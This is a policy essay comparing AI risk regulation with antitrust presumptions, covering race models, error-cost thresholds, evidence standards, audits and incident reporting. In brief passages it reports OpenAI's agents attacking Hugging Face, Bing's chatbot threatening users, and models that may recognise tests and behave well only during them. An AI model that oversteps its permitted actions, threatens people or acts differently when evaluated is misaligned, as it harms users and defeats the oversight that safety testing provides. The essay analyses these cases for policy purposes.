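The Supreme Court's presumption against mergers lasted 11 years before the Court first weakened it in *General Dynamics*. Sixteen years later, in *Baker Hughes*, an appeals court made it much easier to rebut. Biden's AI order lasted less than 15 months. Precedent binds lower courts until the Supreme Court or Congress changes it, whereas a president can revoke an order on his first day in office.

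Legal form cannot be the whole explanation. Merger guidelines are also easy to withdraw, yet the concentration threshold the Justice Department set in 1982 lasted until 2010, and its replacement lasted 13 years. In February 2025, four weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, his appointees kept Biden's merger guidelines. Those guidelines belonged to a series that government lawyers, companies and judges had used for over fifty years. The AI order had no such history, and Trump had campaigned against it. A presumption probably becomes harder to remove as more people rely on it in their work.

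The EU and California put their rules in statutes, and those rules lasted. The EU's compute threshold stayed in place during a year when the Commission was trying to lighten other parts of the AI Act.

Antitrust officials also had far more cases to learn from. John Kwoka had nearly 50 completed mergers to examine. AI policy has a few serious incidents and many releases that did no obvious harm. Suppose developers release 50 models and none causes a catastrophe. If every release carried the same probability of catastrophe, *q*, the chance of such a clean record would be

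(1 − *q*)⁵⁰

The chance of 50 quiet releases in a row is still 5 percent when the risk per release, *q*, is 5.8 percent. By the usual statistical standard, 50 quiet releases cannot rule out a risk of more than one in twenty per release. Ruling out a risk of one in a thousand would take about 3,000. The evidence is weaker still in practice, because each new model may be more dangerous than the last.

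The speed of AI development also makes its effects harder to study. Economists published their study of the Miller and Coors beer venture nine years after the companies combined their operations. David Robinson, who recently left a senior job on OpenAI's safety team, told AP that the time between generations of models is "measured in weeks". A careful study of a model's effects may appear when hardly anyone still uses the model.

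AI developers hold most of the evidence, and outsiders can seldom check what they disclose. AP reported in October that OpenAI had fired three researchers, who said that fear and unclear rules were holding back AI safety work. OpenAI said the researchers had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. In a merger case, the government can demand internal documents and question executives under oath, but federal law gives it no routine power to do this before a company releases an AI model.

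AI regulators do have one advantage, which is that testers can give a model the same task a thousand times and count the failures, while a merger can't be repeated. Testers can also study near misses, as METR did with the messages OpenAI's agents exchanged during the attack on Hugging Face. Officials could therefore learn about AI faster than they learned about mergers, if developers gave them access.

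### Three readings and what they predict

The changes in AI policy could be a faster version of antitrust's cycle, ordinary alternation between the parties, or a rising trend that Trump's return to office briefly interrupted. These explanations lead to different expectations for the next three years.

| Reading | 2027 and 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| A cycle like antitrust's | Officials keep a narrow part of the early presumption, such as testing for hacking, and argue over thresholds | The new president keeps it, whichever party wins |
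| Alternation between parties | Congress pushes for binding rules, Trump blocks them, and Democratic states pass their own | Binding federal rules under a Democrat, and few or none under a Republican |
| A rising trend driven by capabilities | New dangerous abilities lead to stricter rules, even under Trump | Binding checks before release under either party, unless progress in AI slows |

The comparison with antitrust fits the federal policy that came back in June 2026, which was narrower than what Trump had revoked, but it fits the rest less well. Economists lost confidence in the old view of concentration before the courts retreated from it, but there is little sign that AI researchers became less worried about AI risk before January 2025. The presumption also did not weaken everywhere, since the EU's duties for the most capable models took effect in 2025 and California passed its safety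 law the same year. The federal low point lasted about 16 months, while the comparable phase in antitrust took decades.

Party control explains the change in January 2025 better than anything else, but it doesn't explain why the same president changed course in 2026. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, also promised to make his state the center of AI development and later announced a halt to new data center permits. Positions on AI also crossed party lines. One Democratic governor vetoed California's first safety bill, another signed the replacement for Colorado's AI law, and Republicans helped write both of the main safety bills in the House.

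Changes in which party holds power may affect AI policy more in the future than they have so far. Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans, and they gained six governorships in November, bringing their total to 30. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado, will enter Congress as Democrats. If the parties keep moving apart on AI, future presidents will have more reason to undo each other's rules. But about half of Republicans are still more concerned than excited about AI, so a Republican president could not safely ignore the issue.

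The argument from capabilities explains the response to Mythos well. It has most trouble explaining why federal policy loosened in 2025 while models became more capable. Federal law also required less of developers in December 2026 than Biden's order had in late 2023, despite three years of progress. A defender could answer that officials react only when a model does something that frightens them personally. That may be true, but unless defenders specify in advance what would frighten officials, they can explain away any delay.

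A combination of the three explanations seems more plausible than any one alone. New capabilities have largely determined whether officials want to examine a model, while the party in power and the legal form of the rules have determined whether developers must let them. If this is right, Trump would respond to another serious incident with more testing and more pressure on companies, but would resist a binding statute. If he signed one, that would support the explanation based on capabilities.

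If 2027 passes without a major incident and the government still tests new models, the practice will have begun to take hold, as merger guidelines did. If the testing lapses instead, the June order was probably a reaction to one alarming model. The next president's first weeks in 2029 will be another test of whether the practice lasts. Leading the Future has already said it will spend money on the 2028 campaign.

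## Which way should a presumption about AI risk run, and how can it be corrected?

The reasons governments changed their assumptions about AI do not show what they should assume. Under the decision rule, restricting an activity produces the smaller expected loss when the probability of harm, *p*, exceeds *B* / (*B* + *H*), where *H* is the loss from allowing something harmful and *B* is the loss from restricting something harmless. Frank Easterbrook preferred to tolerate doubtful business conduct because competition ends a wrongly tolerated monopoly sooner than courts correct a wrong prohibition. His argument may hold for AI harms that end soon after people notice them but fail for those that might never end.

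### A faulty hiring tool

Suppose a program that ranks job applicants has a 30 percent chance of being faulty. A faulty program costs applicants and employers $1 million a month until somebody finds the fault. Banning a sound program costs $500,000 a month, and the regulator reconsiders a ban only after three years, so the total cost, *B*, is $18 million.

| Time to find the fault | *H* | Threshold for restriction | With *p* = 0.3 |
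|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $6 million | 0.75 | Allow |
| 5 years | $60 million | 0.23 | Restrict |

With these numbers, the regulator should allow the program if people usually find such faults within 42 months.

Competition, which Easterbrook relied on to end the harm, may work slowly with hiring programs. The employer chooses the program, but rejected applicants bear much of the loss and seldom learn why they were rejected. The employer never sees how well they would have done the job.

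Liability could speed up the correction of a mistaken presumption. In Chicago Booth Review's *Can AI Even Be Regulated?* (2025), the economist Sendhil Mullainathan proposed making whoever uses an algorithm fully responsible for the results. A hospital would then answer for a chatbot's bad medical advice as it would for a nurse's. Governments could grant exemptions where they saw a special benefit, such as reading X-rays for people without access to a doctor, and then check whether the exemption did more harm than good.

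This default permits the technology and gives its users a reason to look for faults. It works only if victims can tell that something went wrong, which is a good argument for making employers disclose their use of AI and keep records.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason not to presume harm across a whole field such as hiring. Some hiring software rejects applicants automatically, while some only converts scanned documents into text. If the danger varies more within hiring than between hiring and other fields, presuming harm across the whole field will restrict many harmless tools.

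### Losing control for good

Easterbrook's reason for tolerance would not apply if developers permanently lost control of a powerful system, because no competitor would end the harm and no later court could correct the mistake. A government can at least lift a mistaken restriction, although the history of nuclear power suggests that this may take decades.

Even so, a restriction must prevent enough harm to justify its cost. By the earlier rule, one that costs *c* and removes a fraction *r* of the risk is worthwhile when *r* × *pH* > *c*. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and delaying the most capable models by a year would cost 1 unit, or 20 units if the delay postponed large benefits such as cures for major diseases. The table shows the probability of catastrophe above which the delay is worthwhile.

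| | Delay costs 1 | Delay costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Every leading developer delays, which removes 10% of the risk | 1% | 20% |
| A rival proceeds, so the delay removes only 2% | 5% | Never worthwhile |

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the risk of extinction from AI at 3 percent. Taken at face value, that estimate would justify only one of the four options, a delay that everyone joined and that sacrificed little. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38 percent would not justify any of them.

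A reporting duty that costs 0.01 units and removes only 0.5 percent of the risk would be worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe exceeds 0.2 percent, so both groups should support it. It also matters less if a rival ignores the duty, because reporting barely slows the companies that comply.

These numbers are invented, and someone who counts all future generations might make *H* so large that almost any precaution passes. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations altogether because they think forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases to estimate from, as insurers do for car accidents, nor known rules for calculating the odds, as poker players do. They add that nobody can reliably measure the benefits lost to restrictions.

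That is a good reason not to let a formula decide. But leaving developers alone also relies on a judgment about the risk, and working through the numbers can show that the judgment makes no sense. For example, someone who thinks the risk is 3 percent and opposes even reporting must believe that reports are very expensive or nearly useless.

### What happens when developers race

How much one developer's delay achieves depends on what its rivals do, and economists have begun to model this. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe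 from AGI rises.

The model also has a critical number of firms. Above it, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A simple example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Four firms compete for a prize of 100, and a catastrophe, which has a probability of 50 percent, would cost each of them 150. A firm that races expects

0.5 × 100/4 − 0.5 × 150 = −62.5

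If it withdraws and the others carry on at the same risk, it expects to lose 75, so it races, although it would prefer that nobody did.

This result depends on the assumptions that a catastrophe hurts firms that have withdrawn and that one firm's withdrawal hardly changes the risk. If withdrawing lowered the risk to 40 percent, the firm would expect to lose only 60 and would withdraw. The finding that more firms mean more danger also depends on speed and safety competing for the same resources. It would be weaker if safety research improved products and so helped a firm win.

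UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that limiting computing power may backfire when there are few firms, because a firm with more resources can spend more on safety as well as speed. It also explains that a company may sincerely want common rules while refusing to slow down alone, as in the earlier example of four developers.

The model also conflicts with the antitrust presumption. If extra competitors make AI more dangerous, a merger of two leading laboratories might lower the risk of catastrophe while reducing competition in the way merger law is meant to prevent. In *We’re Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025), a former OpenAI board member, criticizes AI safety advocates for long assuming that fewer leading projects would be safer. Toner thinks that avoiding a catastrophe by giving a few people enormous power would not count as success.

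Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, are more hopeful about voluntary restraint, provided that firms can see what their rivals do. In their model, two firms keep improving their technology until they choose to stop for good. A disaster would wipe out both firms' profits. Each firm continues while the percentage gain in profit from going further exceeds the risk of disaster. If another month would raise profits by 4 percent, a firm continues when the risk is 3 percent but would rather stop when it is 5 percent, as long as its rival stops too.

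When each firm can immediately see the other stop, stopping first is safe, because the rival then has its own reason to stop. The race ends before the danger far outweighs the profits. But both firms may race until disaster if each is slow to learn that the other has stopped, or if each thinks the other is probably the kind of company that never stops. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can do harm, because each firm is then tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

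This model assumes that firms know how dangerous each step is and that all the danger comes from building the technology, not using it. Neither assumption is true of AI today. The result still strengthens the case for reporting duties, since reports that competitors can see and trust would make it safer for any one company to slow down. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably favor a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce a pause.

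In one scenario in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists, with an estimated 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximizes their joint payoff extends the time to 69 months and lowers the chance to 6 percent. If the rule can add at most a year, the chance is still 47 percent.

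Requiring each laboratory to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety, instead of 5 percent, lowers the risk only to 54 percent, because the laboratories respond by racing faster. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, would not slow the race.

Gan takes the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the model is not evidence that the risk is that high. Gan also assumes that safety research steadily makes AI less dangerous. Without that progress, waiting would only prolong exposure to the danger, and even the common rule would not slow development. The model also leaves out what customers gain from AI, so it understates what people would lose under a rule that nearly halts research for years.

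In a comment on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, its writer notes that if the risk is very low and the benefit of winning exceeds the harm of losing, both sides would rather race than pause together. Governments that disagree about the risk may therefore fail to agree on a pause even if they could verify it perfectly.

### Precaution, resilience and competing regulators

The best argument for precaution about the most capable models does not require a high estimate of the risk. New abilities usually appear first at a few companies that can afford to comply with rules, and then spread. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects an expensive ability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. Examining the leading models therefore shows what many people, including criminals, will soon have. Anthropic used Mythos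 as this kind of preview when it gave defenders access first.

Precaution is harder to defend when it means requiring permission, as licensing does. Toner helped organize two workshops in August 2023 on how licensing might work, and their conclusion was that it was not feasible at the time. She also objects in principle to making people with new ideas justify them to a central board, because that suits a world where nobody expects technology to change. But she accepts that AI could end experimentation if it killed people or left them powerless, so she prefers transparency and outside audits to no rules.

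Narayanan and Kapoor want to make society better at absorbing harm. Since nobody knows how likely AI is to turn out extremely dangerous, they favor measures that help either way, such as early warning systems, stronger network defenses and protection for whistleblowers. For example, after automated trading contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators added automatic trading halts.

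They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands. If thousands of products rely on the same model, a single flaw can affect all of them, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If someone then steals the model, society may have no other defenses ready. In terms of the rule, they think *r* could be negative for such restrictions, meaning that the restrictions would increase the danger at any value of *p*. They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject.

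This position is strongest for harms from which society can recover, such as most cyberattacks. It is much weaker against a permanent loss of control, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider speculative. They concede that some of their proposals, including wide release of open models, might make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they recommend being ready to change course. Gan argues for openness because laboratories that published every finding immediately could not gain a lead and would have less reason to race. But in practice laboratories release findings late, and foreign rivals can read them too.

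Ball, who later worked on Trump's AI Action Plan, proposes that the government authorize several private regulators to certify AI developers that volunteer for stricter oversight. In return, a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm its customers caused by misusing its models. Different regulators could try different standards, and people could compare the results. A single agency might also be too slow to keep up with the technology.

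Developers could choose the most lenient regulator. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but they depend on the government noticing the leniency and withdrawing the regulator's authorization. Protection from lawsuits also removes one way to force companies to reveal what they knew. The protection covers misuse by customers, so it probably would not have helped OpenAI when its own agents attacked Hugging Face.

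Under antitrust law, developers that share safety findings or coordinate on precautions risk being accused of colluding. A private regulator could solve this problem if, as Ball suggests, it were authorized to pass the information between them.

### How much evidence should come first?

In a 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, including Narayanan, argued that risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They wanted research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools. RAND and OpenAI measured this risk in their experiments on biological weapons.

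Error-cost reasoning supports part of their argument. Statutes and agencies often outlast the alarm that produced them, so a mistaken commitment can do much more harm than a mistaken first step. It makes sense to require better evidence for a measure that will be hard to undo.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that waiting for evidence can prevent people from getting it. Companies decide what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and many depend on money from AI companies. The 2024 article did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies.

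A good safety record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986.

Casper and colleagues distinguish between limiting what developers may do, as a ban on a food ingredient does, and regulating how they do it, as a nutrition label requirement does. They accept that ignorance may justify postponing a ban but consider it a reason to require labels. They list 15 measures that would produce evidence about AI, including registration of leading models, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one.

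They also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's campaigns to delay regulation. The comparison shows how companies can exploit such calls, but not that Bommasani and his colleagues were wrong. They treat the burden of needless paperwork as practically negligible, which is true of registering a model but not of every duty on their list. The FTC's expanded merger form was also meant to produce evidence, and a judge struck it down partly because the agency could not show that the form would have caught a single illegal merger.

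The two groups' positions are closer than they sound. Neither group's argument rules out requiring transparency and incident reporting. Bommasani was a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by Newsom, which recommended both. The groups mainly disagree about stronger measures, such as SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

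On balance, governments should presume that the most capable models may be dangerous enough to examine, and should make developers produce the evidence. They should need stronger grounds to stop a model, such as tests showing a specific dangerous ability. Stopping it will achieve much more if the same rule binds the developer's rivals. Where the harm is recoverable, as with a bad hiring decision, governments should presume in favor of allowing the use, while requiring disclosure and imposing liability so that people find mistakes quickly.

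### Ways to change a rule that is wrong

Any of these presumptions could be mistaken, so the law needs a way to correct them. A rebuttal procedure corrects a presumption in one case without changing it for others, as it did for the coal producers in *General Dynamics*. The test for rebuttal must be possible to meet, which it barely was for mergers in the 1960s, but not so easy that almost any evidence defeats the presumption.

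For AI, the main difficulty is the quality of the tests. Suppose a regulator puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 5 percent and will clear it only below 1 percent. Suppose also that a safe model always passes the test and a dangerous one passes half the time. A pass then lowers the estimate only to about 2.6 percent. For a pass to be enough to clear the model, the test would have to catch about 81 percent of dangerous models. That is hard to establish if a model can recognize a test and behave well during it.

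An adjustable threshold lets officials correct a rule for everyone at once. The American merger agencies have changed their main HHI threshold twice since 1982 without a new statute. Compute thresholds need more frequent changes. Ball estimates that AI algorithms improve by roughly 400 percent a year. Even if the computation needed for the same ability fell by only three-quarters each year, developers in 2026 could match a 2023 model that took 10²⁶ operations with about 1.6 × 10²⁴, well below the European threshold.

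Any compute threshold goes out of date, so Ball would regulate the leading companies instead of individual models. This approach could miss a small company with a dangerous model.

Adjusting thresholds also invites lobbying. Companies just above a threshold gain directly from raising it, while few organized groups gain as much from lowering it. Officials would be easier to hold to account if they published the reason for each threshold and what evidence would change it, which the merger agencies did not do in 2023.

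An expiry date makes a rule's supporters defend it again. After the September 2001 terrorist attacks, Congress gave investigators new surveillance powers and set 16 of them to expire at the end of 2005. It then made 14 permanent, which suggests how easily renewal can become routine. But by the time one of the remaining powers came up for renewal in 2015, a leak had revealed that the government was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress ended that practice.

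The same power lapsed in 2020 when Congress and the president could not agree on a renewal. An expiry date can remove a good rule only because politicians are deadlocked. That may be acceptable for rules on hiring software, which Congress could restore later. For rules meant to prevent catastrophe, it would be safer to require a review by a fixed date and keep the rules in force until the review is finished.

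### Ways to find out that it is wrong

None of these procedures helps much unless officials learn about mistakes. Aviation has an unusually good system for reporting them. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines. In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports of such near misses. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who report their own unintentional violations.

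AI developers have weaker incentives to be candid. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that written records of dangers can hurt them in court. Public databases are no substitute. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports and so reflects what journalists find interesting. Even with complete reports, nobody could tell how risky a system is without knowing how often people use it, because a count of ten failures that would be alarming in a thousand uses might not be in a billion.

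An independent audit checks what a company reports about itself. Its usual weakness is that the company chooses and pays the auditor. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for services other than auditing, and collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, but companies still choose their own auditors.

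*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors hired by factories regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. AI regulators could copy this design, although rechecking an assessment of catastrophic risk is much harder than rechecking a pollution reading.

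Retrospective studies like those of mergers test whether a presumption predicted harm correctly, but they often take years. They also cannot show what would have happened if agencies had allowed the mergers they blocked. A study of AI models would have the same gap, since there is no record of the harm or benefit that releasing an unreleased model would have caused.

Regulators could get faster answers by writing down, before each release, which harms might follow and how likely they think each one is. After 50 releases, they could check whether the harms they had rated at 20 percent happened about 20 percent of the time. This would work for fraud, hacking and other harms common enough to count. For a catastrophe that might happen only once, they could at best study near misses and check whether their tests had predicted them.
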